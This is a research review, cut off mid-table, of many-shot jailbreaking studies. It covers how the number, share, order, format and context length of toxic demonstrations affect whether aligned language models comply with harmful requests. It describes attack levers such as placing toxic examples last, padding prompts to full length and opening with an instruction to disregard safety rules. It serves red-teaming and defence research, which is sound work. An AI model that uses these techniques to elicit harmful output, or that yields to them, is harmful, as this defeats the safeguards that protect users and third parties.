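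The results for different model sizes support the link with learning ability. Anil and colleagues compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and found that on many tasks the larger ones had larger exponents, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach the same probability of a harmful answer. With C = 12 and K = 0, as in the invented example, a model with α = 0.5 reaches a negative log-likelihood of 3 after 16 demonstrations, while a model with α = 0.25 needs 256.

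Ordinary safety training raised the starting point of the curve but did not reduce the exponent. As a result, attackers needed more demonstrations, but adding them still increased harmful responses.

### The replication on Llama-3.1-8B

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found a power law in a newer model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used three sets of harmful questions and one set of insults, with 100 test questions from each. They increased the number of demonstrations in steps of two, up to 48 for most sets, about as many as fit in the context window they used.

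For each test question, the researchers added new demonstrations to those already in the prompt. This makes the effect of the number of demonstrations easier to see, because a fresh random selection at every step could contain stronger or weaker examples. They also divided the negative log-likelihood by the number of tokens in the answer so that long answers did not dominate the average.

The harmful answers became steadily more probable as the number of demonstrations grew. Ackerman and Panickssery also had the model write its own responses and used two commercial models to judge whether they were appropriate. Four demonstrations generally had little effect, and on one set of harmful questions, 94% of the responses were still appropriate. With the maximum number of demonstrations, the model was highly susceptible to them.

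The replication extends the finding to a model released after the original experiments, but it is not fully independent, because Panickssery is also an author of the original paper. It also covers a shorter range, from 2 to 48 demonstrations, over which several kinds of curve can look like a power law. The replication is therefore stronger evidence for a steady decline than for the exact formula.

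### Newer models and exceptions

Wei, Anil and their colleagues tested models from 2023. Tests from 2025 and 2026 still find that harmful responses usually increase with the number of toxic demonstrations, but with clear exceptions.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports the broadest recent result, from tests of seven models that process both images and text, including GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.5 and four sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL. The attack success rate rose with the number of toxic demonstrations in every model and with every type of input. Recent commercial models are therefore not immune, although a consistent rise is not necessarily a large one.

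*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested models on HarmBench with 0 to 256 demonstrations. The paper is mainly about models with selected weights removed, but in the unmodified models used for comparison, responses became more harmful as the number of demonstrations grew.

The same paper identifies a measurement problem that could exaggerate such a rise. A prompt with hundreds of toxic demonstrations contains a lot of harmful text, and a model that handles long prompts poorly may repeat some of it without answering the request. A judge that looks only for harmful content would count this as a success, so if models repeat more text as prompts get longer, the measured rate could rise even though they give no more real help. Searching for refusal phrases doesn't solve the problem, because repeated text contains no refusal. The researchers therefore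 used StrongREJECT scores, and the unmodified models still showed the rise.

A change inside the model also suggests that the effect is real. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that a model's internal representation of the test request moves away from the region associated with refusal, and that how far it moves depends on the number of demonstrations.

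Newer models can also react to very few demonstrations. Dai and Patel put four in each prompt and varied how many were toxic. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, the compliance rate differed between these mixtures by more than chance could plausibly explain. Ackerman and Panickssery had found little effect with four demonstrations in the same Llama model, but Dai and Patel ran 2,808 tests for each mixture, enough to detect much smaller differences. They also replaced toxic demonstrations with benign ones rather than leaving them out, so some of the difference may come from benign demonstrations that made Llama refuse more.

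GPT-OSS-20B is the clearest exception in Dai and Patel's study. Its compliance rate stayed low at every total they tested, from 4 to 128 demonstrations, even when all of them were toxic. With 32 or more demonstrations, the share that were toxic had a small but statistically detectable effect. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained the model to resist such prompts. If so, in-context learning does not inevitably cause harmful responses to increase with toxic demonstrations, at least up to 128 demonstrations.

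Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025), in *PANDAS*, found that adding demonstrations does not always raise the attack success rate. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate peaked at 64 demonstrations. They suggest that small models may make poor use of long prompts, or that developers may have trained some models against this kind of attack.

Even where the rate does rise, the number of demonstrations may not be the only cause, because each one also makes the prompt longer.

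## What models take from the examples: harmful content, compliance, order, format and length

Each toxic demonstration adds harmful content and an example of compliance to the prompt, repeats the same format, and makes the prompt longer. Experiments that only increase the number of toxic demonstrations can't separate the effects of these changes.

On harmless tasks, the layout of the examples can matter more than whether their answers are correct. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models, including GPT-3, 16 examples of tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, performance fell by no more than five percentage points for nearly all the models, and it usually remained better than with no examples.

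Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually reduced it by 3 to 16 points, and listing only the texts or only the labels removed most of the benefit of the examples. The researchers concluded that the models mainly used the examples to learn the format, the possible labels and the kind of text to expect.

If the same were true of safety, benign demonstrations might weaken refusals as much as toxic ones, because both show a request followed by an answer. But Min and colleagues tested only classification and multiple-choice tasks, which gave the models no reason to refuse. They also cite later work in which reversed labels substantially lowered performance.

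### Three hypotheses about mixed demonstrations

Dai and Patel tested the idea on harmful requests by mixing benign and toxic demonstrations in the same prompt. They used four models (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B), 1,404 harmful test requests and 4 to 128 demonstrations per prompt. For each number of demonstrations, they set the fraction of harmful demonstrations, φ, to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

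The same model, a version of GPT-OSS-20B without its refusals, wrote the answers in both kinds of demonstration. The researchers cut each demonstration to 2,000 characters and kept the test requests separate from those in the demonstrations.

They compared three hypotheses about what determines the compliance rate. Here N_h is the number of toxic demonstrations and N_b the number of benign ones.

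| Hypothesis | What determines compliance | Replacing benign demonstrations with toxic ones | Adding benign demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total count | N_b + N_h | No effect | Same effect as adding toxic ones |
| Harmful count | N_h only | Raises compliance | No effect |
| Joint count | N_b and N_h separately | Can change compliance | Raises compliance (amplification) or lowers it (dilution) |

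Under the total-count hypothesis, the model learns that the assistant complies with any request. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, the model learns nothing new from benign demonstrations, since it already answers harmless requests. Under the joint-count hypothesis, both kinds of demonstration can matter, and their effects may differ in strength or direction.

### Toxic and benign demonstrations have different effects

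To test the total-count hypothesis, Dai and Patel held the total fixed and used a chi-square test to compare compliance rates at the five harmful fractions. The test sums (observed − expected)² / expected over the groups, where the expected counts assume that every group has the same compliance rate. If 30% of all responses complied, for example, the expected count would be about 842 compliant responses among the 2,808 at each fraction. Because they ran the test at six totals, they required a p-value below 0.0083 instead of the usual 0.05.

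The total-count prediction failed for Llama, OLMo and Gemma at every total, and their compliance generally rose with the harmful fraction. Compliance stayed low in GPT-OSS-20B, but its small differences were still significant at totals of 8, 32, 64 and 128. Dai and Patel therefore reject the total-count hypothesis for all four models.

The rejection is less secure for GPT-OSS-20B because it depends on which benign examples are used. The main experiment used general conversations from UltraChat. As a check, the researchers had another model rewrite the harmful requests as harmless ones with a similar sentence structure, and cut the resulting examples to match the toxic ones in length. With these examples, GPT-OSS-20B showed no significant difference at any total. The other three models still showed one at every total, so differences in length or sentence structure are unlikely to explain their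 results.

A third source, OR-Bench, supplied harmless requests on safety-related subjects. Compliance again rose with the fraction of harmful demonstrations in the three susceptible models, although OLMo's difference was not significant with only four demonstrations. Dai and Patel conclude that models respond to whether the request in a demonstration is actually harmful. Every toxic demonstration contains both a harmful request and a harmful answer, so their design can't show which matters more.

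### Benign demonstrations can strengthen refusals

To test the harmful-count hypothesis, Dai and Patel fixed the number of toxic demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and added benign ones. They analysed the results with their logistic regression, which here includes a term for benign demonstrations:

log[P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁ · log(N_h + 1) + β₂ · log(N_b + 1)

β₂ measures the effect of benign demonstrations when the number of toxic ones stays the same. A positive β₂ means amplification, a negative one means dilution, and a value near zero supports the harmful-count hypothesis.

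With natural logarithms, adding N_b benign demonstrations multiplies the odds of compliance by (N_b + 1) raised to the power β₂. The third column of the table shows this multiplier for 31 benign demonstrations.

| Model | β₂ | Odds multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.2010 | 0.50 | Dilution |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.1782 | 0.54 | Dilution |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.0118 | 0.96 | No detectable effect (p = 0.11) |
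| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.0319 | 1.12 | Slight amplification (p = 0.011) |

If Gemma complied with half of the requests after some number of toxic demonstrations, the equation predicts that adding 31 benign ones would lower its compliance rate to about 33%. For GPT-OSS-20B, adding 31 benign demonstrations would raise a compliance rate of 10% to only about 11%.

Putting benign demonstrations before the toxic ones made the prompt longer without separating the toxic ones from the test request. Llama and Gemma complied less often with these longer prompts, so over the lengths tested, extra text alone can't explain why toxic demonstrations make these two models comply more often.

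Dai and Patel suggest that benign demonstrations reinforce Llama's and Gemma's role as a helpful and harmless assistant, even when the demonstrations have nothing to do with safety. For GPT-OSS-20B, they suspect that OpenAI's training against many-shot attacks didn't include prompts that mix benign and harmful demonstrations. They didn't test either explanation.

### Preference optimization changes the effect

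The three published versions of OLMo-3.1-32B show that its reaction to benign demonstrations changed during DPO. After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.0919, which means that 31 benign demonstrations would multiply the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.38. After DPO, β₂ was −0.0114 and no longer differed significantly from zero. The final round of reinforcement learning barely changed β₂ but lowered the overall compliance rate.

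Supervised fine-tuning seems to have left OLMo's refusals tied to its general willingness to help, so examples of ordinary helpfulness also made it more willing to answer harmful requests. DPO then removed this side effect. Dai and Patel call preference optimization the critical stage, but their results come from only one series of models. They also don't know whether DPO changed how the model represents harmful requests or only how it behaves.

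DPO did not make OLMo immune to toxic demonstrations. The finished model still complied more often as the harmful fraction rose.

### Toxic demonstrations near the end have the most influence

Dai and Patel also arranged 64 demonstrations in five orders, with the toxic ones first, in the middle, last, alternating with the benign ones, or at random positions.

With 32 demonstrations of each kind, the three susceptible models complied most often when the toxic ones came last. They complied less often when the order was alternating or random, and least often when the toxic ones came first or in the middle. Compliance was about 35 percentage points higher with the toxic demonstrations last than with them first in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. In GPT-OSS-20B, the order changed compliance by at most one or two points.

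First and middle positions gave almost the same rates, so distance from the test request doesn't seem to have a steady effect. The rates depended on whether there were toxic demonstrations close to the request.

The order of the demonstrations can matter more than whether any are toxic. Given 16 toxic and 48 benign demonstrations, Gemma complied with 51.1% of requests when the toxic ones came last and 22% to 32% in the other orders. Without any demonstrations it complied with 22.4%, so in some orders the toxic ones had almost no net effect. The other experiments put the toxic demonstrations last by default, so their results show the models close to their most vulnerable.

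Two results differed from the usual ranking, perhaps because of how the researchers alternated the demonstrations. When one kind ran out, they put the rest of the other kind at the end. With 48 toxic demonstrations and 16 benign ones, the "alternating" prompt therefore ended with 32 toxic ones, and Gemma complied with 72.5% of requests, slightly more than in the toxic-last order (68.3%). With 16 toxic demonstrations and 48 benign ones, the prompt ended with 32 benign ones, and Llama complied with 16.7% of requests, less than when the toxic ones came first (19.7%).

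### Copying the format without complying

A model may copy the format of the demonstrations without copying their compliance. To measure the two separately, Dai and Patel began every demonstration response with the neutral label "Answer:" in one condition and with the same short phrase agreeing to help in the other. They then checked how often the models began their own responses the same way.

Llama often copied the demonstrations' format even when it refused. With equal numbers of toxic and benign demonstrations, 86.9% of its refusals began with the neutral label and 51.5% with the agreeable phrase. A search for agreeable openings would therefore misclassify many of its refusals as compliance.

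The harmful fraction affected Llama's compliance much more than its copying of the neutral label. As the fraction rose from 0.25 to 0.75, compliance went from 10.5 points below the zero-shot rate to 17.0 points above it, while Llama copied the label in 86% to 92% of responses.

Gemma, by contrast, used the agreeable phrase in 52.1% of its compliant responses but in only 0.1% of its refusals. Dai and Patel interpret this to mean that refusing overrides everything the model has picked up from the examples. OLMo was closer to Llama and copied the agreeable phrase in 15% to 18% of its refusals.

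These results count against the simple explanation that a model complies because it has learned the format. But format can still affect compliance. Adding the agreeable phrase to the demonstrations raised compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo and lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. The phrase may have made Gemma more likely to treat the prompt as suspicious, or disrupted the way Gemma normally begins an answer.

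### The case for context length

By contrast, *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* argues that the length of the prompt matters more than how many demonstrations it contains or how harmful they are.

The researchers tested models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families with prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens. They used 50 requests that models had refused in a zero-shot test, and GPT-4o judged the responses. After the first experiments, every prompt began with an adversarial instruction to disregard the model's safety rules.

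Some prompts filled the available length with 128 long toxic demonstrations, 512 medium-length ones or 2,048 short ones. Others filled it with benign demonstrations, a single example repeated 512 times, essays, or placeholder text in imitation Latin. The table gives the attack success rates, as percentages, at or near the full length.

| Material | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
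|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 35.8 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 128 toxic | 92.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |
| 512 toxic | 86.6 | 14.2 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 84.8 |
| 2,048 toxic | 64.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| 256 toxic, 256 benign | 50.0 | 1.2 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.7 |
| 512 benign | 70.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 33.1 |
| One toxic, repeated | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 79.1 |
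| One benign, repeated | 8.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 84.5 |
| 512 meaningless pairs | 10.0 | 12.4 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 76.0 |
| Essays | 67.6 | 16.4 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 14.7 |
| Meaningless prose | 18.4 | 26.8 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 95.3 |

The best evidence that length matters comes from Qwen2.5-7B. With 128 toxic demonstrations, the attack success rate was 2.0% when the demonstrations were short (roughly 8,000 tokens in all), 4.4% at medium length (32,000 tokens) and 92.0% when they filled the prompt. The number of demonstrations stayed the same, so it can't account for the jump. When the prompt was full, using 16 times as many demonstrations produced a lower rate.

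Llama-3.1-70B also became very vulnerable at full length, where meaningless prose alone raised its rate from about 3% to 95.3%. This is hard to explain as learning from examples, because the text contained none. At shorter lengths, however, the model's results were erratic. With 128 toxic demonstrations, its rate was 68.0% at about 8,000 tokens and 4.2% at about 32,000.

Longer prompts weren't consistently more dangerous for the other four models. Three of them stayed below 14% with every kind of full-length prompt. Qwen2.5-14B was safer with every kind of long text in the table than with no text, but full-length prompts of toxic demonstrations on a single subject raised its rate for five of the six subjects tested. For psychology, the rate rose from 35.6% to 72.0%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers tested with its safety filters off, also became safer when they repeated a single example.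 Its rate fell from about 13% with no examples to 3.0% with 512 copies of a benign one, and from about 14% to 0.8% with 512 copies of a toxic one.

### Content still matters in long prompts

The same data show that content has a large effect apart from length. At full length, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful responses to 86.6% of requests after toxic demonstrations and 10.0% after meaningless pairs. Like the meaningless pairs, one toxic demonstration repeated 512 times did not have the effect of varied toxic demonstrations on this model, so variety may have contributed.

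For Llama-3.1-70B, content had its largest effect in short prompts. With eight demonstrations and the adversarial instruction, the attack success rate was 4.0% when all the demonstrations were toxic, 29.0% when toxic and benign ones were mixed, and 89.5% when all were benign. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* correctly presents such results as evidence that harmful content is unnecessary, but the gap of more than 85 points also means that the model distinguished between toxic and benign demonstrations.

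Safety training may explain why toxic demonstrations were less effective here than benign ones. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks, so a series of harmful answers could have prompted refusals that harmless answers did not. The result for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no instruction training, fits this explanation. The base model was more vulnerable after toxic demonstrations than after benign ones, while the instruction-trained model showed the reverse.

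The researchers compared six subjects, including crime, privacy and discrimination, and concluded that the choice of subject made little difference. The curves for the six subjects had similar shapes, but the rates could differ widely. With the longest prompts, Llama-3.1-70B's rate was 42.8% after examples of discrimination and 100% after examples of crime.

### Long prompts without demonstrations

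Other experiments have tested length without demonstrations. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks and harmless counterparts. In most tests, the agents received up to 200,000 tokens of padding.

Padding the prompt with random tokens made one model refuse more often and another less often. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of padding. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% without padding and fewer as the padding grew. The paper is inconsistent about the size of this drop, which is to about 10% in the abstract but by half in the results section. GPT-5's refusal rate was very high and did not decrease.

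A lower refusal rate did not necessarily mean more harm. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast refused fewer requests but could no longer carry them out, as its score fell to zero even on harmless tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the extra refusals in other models were unrelated to safety. The kind of padding and its position also affected performance.

*LongSafety* (2025) paired instructions with documents cut to different lengths. Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the documents grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words but changed little after that. The researchers shortened the documents by keeping the paragraphs most relevant to the safety issue, so the sudden drop in safety may reflect the content of those 500 words more than their length.

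*LongGuard* (2026) separated the effect of length from that of dilution in safety classifiers, which screen text for harm but don't answer requests. As the benign text around an unsafe passage grew from the shortest to the longest setting, detection of unsafe inputs fell from 76.04% to 25.10%. When the researchers instead repeated the unsafe passage to fill the longest setting, detection was 42.4 percentage points higher. For these classifiers, diluting the harmful text mattered more than length. Models that answer requests may behave differently, but the result shows why experiments need to control length and content separately.

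### Reconciling the two studies

Differences in length probably explain much of the disagreement. Dai and Patel used at most 128 demonstrations of 2,000 characters, or about 64,000 tokens at four characters per token. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, the sharpest increases came beyond that point. Between about 64,000 and 128,000 tokens of medium-length toxic demonstrations, the attack success rate rose from 6.8% to 86.6% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 4.0% to 84.8% in Llama-3.1-70B. Harmful content could therefore determine whether an attack succeeds in moderately long prompts, while some models often fail to refuse near the maximum length whatever the prompt contains.

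Length can't explain the two studies' conflicting results for Llama-3.1-8B. Dai and Patel found that the model complied with about 51% of requests after 48 toxic and 16 benign demonstrations. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, it gave no harmful responses after any number of toxic demonstrations from 1 to 512 when the prompt began with an ordinary, harmless instruction.

The test requests are a likely reason. Llama complied with 33.8% of Dai and Patel's requests even without demonstrations, whereas the other study excluded requests that models answered in its zero-shot test and kept only 50 clearly harmful ones. Toxic demonstrations might change a model's response to a borderline request but not to a clearly harmful one. The layouts also differed. Dai and Patel presented their demonstrations as earlier turns in a conversation, while the other study used a transcript with speaker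 labels.

One study counts non-refusals and the other counts unsafe responses, but this difference is smaller than it seems because GPT-4o, as the judge, was also told to focus on whether the model had accepted or refused the request. Both methods could therefore count a useless answer as a success.

Negative log-likelihood gives a different result from either measure. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, it fell steadily for Llama-3.1-8B as toxic demonstrations accumulated, meaning that harmful text became more probable, but the attack success rate stayed close to zero at most demonstration counts.

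Length is thus the main factor for some models in very long prompts, but not in general. Dai and Patel provide the better evidence on harmful content at moderate lengths, because they tested many more requests, matched the length of the two kinds of demonstration in one comparison, and didn't instruct the models to ignore their safety rules. Neither study varied the fraction of harmful demonstrations at 128,000 tokens without such an instruction, so the role of content in the longest ordinary prompts remains uncertain.

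## Is the unsafety of responses proportional to the toxicity of the examples?

Toxic demonstrations make many aligned models comply with harmful requests more often, but the evidence does not support proportionality between the toxicity of the examples and the unsafety of the responses as a general rule. Compliance often rises with the share and the number of toxic demonstrations, but depending on the model, it may rise at a changing rate, level off or stay flat. Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would show whether unsafety is proportional to the severity of the examples or the offensiveness of their wording.

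### Proportional, increasing and correlated

Let x be the toxicity of the examples and y the unsafety of the responses. They are proportional if

y = c · x

for some constant c. Doubling x then doubles y, and examples with no toxicity lead to no unsafe responses. Many models fail the second condition, because they give some unsafe answers even to direct requests. A looser version allows for this with a baseline, b:

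y = b + c · x

In this version, only the increase in unsafety above the baseline is proportional to toxicity, so equal steps in toxicity should still add equal amounts of unsafety.

An increasing relationship is much easier to satisfy than a proportional one, since y may rise by any amount at any point. The correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely the points lie to a sloping straight line, and r² is the share of the variance in y that the line accounts for. Neither number gives the slope or the baseline.

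The table uses invented rates of unsafe responses to show how little a high correlation says about proportionality.

| Toxicity of the examples | Proportional | Line with a baseline | Accelerating | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 34% | 4% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 38% | 16% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 42% | 36% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 46% | 64% | 80% |
| Correlation (r) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

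When toxicity doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the unsafe rate doubles in the proportional column, rises by about a fifth in the next, quadruples in the accelerating column and becomes 16 times as high in the last.

### Four meanings of toxicity

The claim also depends on what "toxicity" means, and studies of prompts use at least four meanings.

| Meaning | What it measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Text score | How likely readers are to find the wording toxic | Probability from 0 to 1 |
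| Severity | How much harm the content could do | Usually ranked levels |
| Share | The fraction of demonstrations that are toxic (φ) | 0 to 1 |
| Number | How many toxic demonstrations the prompt contains | Count |

Different measures of the examples' toxicity can change independently. A crude insult, for instance, has a high toxicity score for its text but low severity. Adding benign demonstrations lowers the share of toxic ones without changing their number.

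Whether proportionality can be tested also depends on the scale used to measure toxicity. Doubling the number or share of toxic examples has a clear meaning. A text score of 0.8 means that a reader is twice as likely to call the text toxic as at 0.4, which doesn't mean the text is twice as offensive. Severity levels are usually only ranks, so level 2 is worse than level 1 but not necessarily twice as bad. Researchers can use ranks to test whether unsafety increases with severity, but not whether it increases proportionally.

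### Text scores in human writing and pretrained models

Most of the evidence on text scores comes from experiments in which a model continues a passage from the web. These experiments test whether toxic text leads to more toxic text. The passages are not demonstrations, because they don't pair requests with responses or show an assistant complying.

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective API's toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half and scored each half for toxicity. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.08), and the toxicity was usually in only one half.

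The researchers' choice of sentences probably lowered this correlation. If a whole sentence scores above 0.75 and its first half is harmless, the toxicity must be in the second half. The correlation in this collection is therefore a poor guide to how people in general continue toxic text.

Gehman and colleagues then gave the first halves to five pretrained models and generated 25 continuations of each. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation (a score of 0.5 or more) for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the non-toxic ones. The other four models showed a similar gap. Non-toxic prompts often led to toxic text, so the toxicity of these models' output was not strictly proportional to the toxicity of the prompt.

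The comparison also depends on the number of continuations generated per prompt, which was 25. If every continuation after a given type of prompt had the same independent chance of being toxic, GPT-3's rates would correspond to about 7.8% per continuation after toxic prompts and 2.7% after non-toxic ones. The first rate is 2.9 times the second, compared with 1.7 times for the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. A relationship can therefore look proportional on one measure and not on another, even though both measures rise.

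The large pretrained models Gopher, from DeepMind, and GLaM, from Google, both produced more toxic continuations as their prompts became more toxic. GLaM's toxicity followed that of the prompts closely, whereas human-written continuations of the same prompts became slightly less toxic. Within the Gopher family, larger models matched the toxicity of their prompts better, up to about seven billion parameters. These results come closest to proportionality in the research that scores the toxicity of text, but neither model had the safety training of an aligned assistant. When Gopher's prompt described it as a respectful conversational assistant, larger models no longer gave more toxic responses.

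### Text scores after alignment training

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) is a larger study that includes models with alignment training. The researchers collected 425,000 web passages in 17 languages and tested 62 models on a sample of 5,000 passages per language. They expected a model's tendency to produce toxic text "to be proportional to the toxicity of the input prompt", but they tested this with correlations, which can't confirm that the relationship is proportional.

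| Models | All prompts | Low-toxicity prompts | High-toxicity prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.49 | – | – |
| Pretrained only | 0.65 | – | – |
| Trained to follow instructions | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Trained on preferences | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

A dash means the paper's main text gives no figure. The overall correlation of 0.49 means that a linear fit on prompt toxicity accounts for about a quarter of the variance in the toxicity of the continuations (0.49² ≈ 0.24). The rest comes from other factors, including chance and differences between models and languages. Jain and colleagues found continuations across the whole range of toxicity, whatever the prompt's score.

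For preference-tuned models, the closest group here to aligned assistants, prompt toxicity explains about 18% of the variance in response toxicity among low-toxicity prompts but less than 3% among high-toxicity ones. Jain and colleagues take this as a sign that preference-tuned models have better safeguards against highly toxic prompts.

That explanation is plausible, but the average toxicity of the continuations could also level off once prompts become toxic enough, or the model could decline some highly toxic prompts and continue others with equally toxic text. The second pattern would weaken the correlation by scattering the results, even if the average kept rising. Splitting the prompts into two groups also weakens the correlation in each, because the scores vary less within a group. This helps explain why both correlations are below 0.49, but it explains the gap between them only if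 the scores varied much less among the highly toxic prompts.

Errors in the toxicity scores add to the uncertainty. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 GPT-2 continuations themselves, their judgments had a correlation of only 0.65 with Perspective API's scores. Random errors make a relationship look weaker than it is, but errors that affect the prompt and continuation scores in the same way can make it look stronger. For instance, the classifier tends to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minority groups, so a harmless mention in both prompt and continuation would raise both scores.

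The link is even weaker for ordinary requests. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) scored the toxicity of 52,002 instructions and GPT-4's responses and found a correlation of 0.335, or about 11% of the variance. The correlation ranged from 0.180 for recommendations to 0.416 for requests for information. They conclude that a prompt's toxicity may not reliably predict the toxicity of the response. However, the responses had an average score of 0.027 and only 13 pairs scored above 0.5, so the result mostly concerns differences between harmless texts.

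In one case from the same study, a worse request produced a less toxic response. GPT-4 regularly wrote insults when asked for them in plain language, with an average toxicity score of 0.478, but it refused when the researchers asked for insults aimed at an identifiable group. Alignment training can produce this kind of reversal, which would not happen if the toxicity of the response rose in proportion to that of the request.

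Toxicity scores measure safety only partly. On the English prompts, Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between Perspective API's scores and those of Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to detect unsafe text. Perspective API was better at detecting open abuse, while Llama Guard was better at detecting subtler dangers. So even if the toxicity of responses were proportional to the toxicity of the examples, dangerous advice may not follow the same pattern.

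### Severity of the harm

Two studies from 2026 compare the severity of prompts and responses. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) gave seven models toxic and non-toxic passages to continue. The type of toxicity, such as insult or profanity, often carried over from the prompt to the response, but the researchers found no consistent pattern in how severe the responses were.

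This conclusion rests on little evidence. The researchers picked outputs arbitrarily from those with toxicity scores of at least 0.7, which removed nearly all the mild responses before the comparison. The five examples in their results are all of moderate or high severity, and the prompts have no separate severity ratings. A relationship between the toxicity of the prompts and the severity of the responses could exist without showing up in such a sample.

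Their larger comparison shows that toxic prompts lead to more toxic output, even after instruction training. They report a toxicity probability of 98.75% for the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B after toxic prompts and 20.33% after non-toxic ones. For the instruction-trained version, the figures are 62.79% and 2.58%. The paper describes this measure as an average toxicity score, but for several models it is higher than the expected maximum score, which is impossible for an average. It is more likely the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic output. The comparison can't show whether output toxicity rises linearly with prompt toxicity, because it has only two groups of prompts and a straight line fits any two points.

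*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) has much better data on severity. Annotators at Microsoft wrote 1,250 prompts about hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and sent 289 of them to GPT-4 and 961 to GPT-5.1. They rated the severity of each prompt and each response separately as safe, low, medium or high.

The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. Among harmful prompts, 89.3% received a less severe response. Only 141 responses contained harm, and seven of those reached the highest level.

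Based on the counts in the paper, about 13% of the 854 harmful prompts and 8% of the 396 safe ones led to a harmful response. If harm in the response were strictly proportional to harm in the prompt, the safe prompts would have produced none. All seven high-severity responses came from harmful prompts, while the 32 harmful responses to safe prompts were of low or medium severity.

The relationship also depends on the subject. Prompts with sexual content led to sexual responses that the annotators rated as harmful in 24.9% of cases, compared with 7.3% to 11.3% in the other three categories, so a single constant c could not describe all four. Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 600 public prompts and six models, using GPT-5 as the judge, and again found that most harmful prompts (86.6%) received a less severe response. This check is weaker because GPT-5 often disagreed with people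 in the main study about which responses were harmful.

All of these prompts were single requests. The results show that aligned models' responses aren't simply as severe as the prompts, but a model might treat a severe example of compliance differently from a severe request.

### Share of toxic demonstrations

The best test for demonstrations comes from Dai and Patel, who varied the harmful fraction of the demonstrations from 0 to 1 in equal steps. They report most of the compliance rates only in graphs, but the rates they state as numbers are enough to reject strict proportionality in two models. With 64 demonstrations, tripling the harmful fraction from 0.25 to 0.75 raised compliance from about 23% to 51% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 51% to 68% in Gemma-4-31B. If compliance were proportional to the harmful fraction, both rates would have tripled, which is impossible for Gemma because its rate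 would exceed 100%.

A linear relationship with a nonzero baseline could still hold for Llama, since two points can't rule it out, though it fits Gemma poorly. A straight line through Gemma's two rates predicts that it would comply with about 43% of harmful requests after 64 benign demonstrations and no toxic ones. But Gemma complied with only 22.4% when it had no demonstrations, and benign demonstrations tended to lower its compliance. Its compliance therefore probably rises steeply when the share of toxic demonstrations is small and more slowly when the share is larger.

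GPT-OSS-20B's compliance barely changes with the toxic share of the demonstrations, while OLMo-3.1-32B's rises. For OLMo, a chi-square test for differences between the five shares gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰ with 64 demonstrations and 10⁻⁹ with 128. Both tests used the same number of responses, so the toxic share probably made less difference in the longer prompt.

These experiments can't completely isolate the effect of the share of demonstrations that are toxic. When the total number of demonstrations is fixed, a larger share also means more toxic demonstrations and fewer benign ones. When the total changes, the same share means a different number of toxic demonstrations. A claim about the share alone would have to hold at every total, and OLMo's results suggest that it does not.

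### Number of toxic demonstrations

If the attack success rate were proportional to the number of toxic demonstrations, the rate divided by that number would be constant. The table shows this ratio for the AdvBench results of Wei and colleagues, in percentage points per demonstration.

| Demonstrations | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Qwen | GPT-4 |
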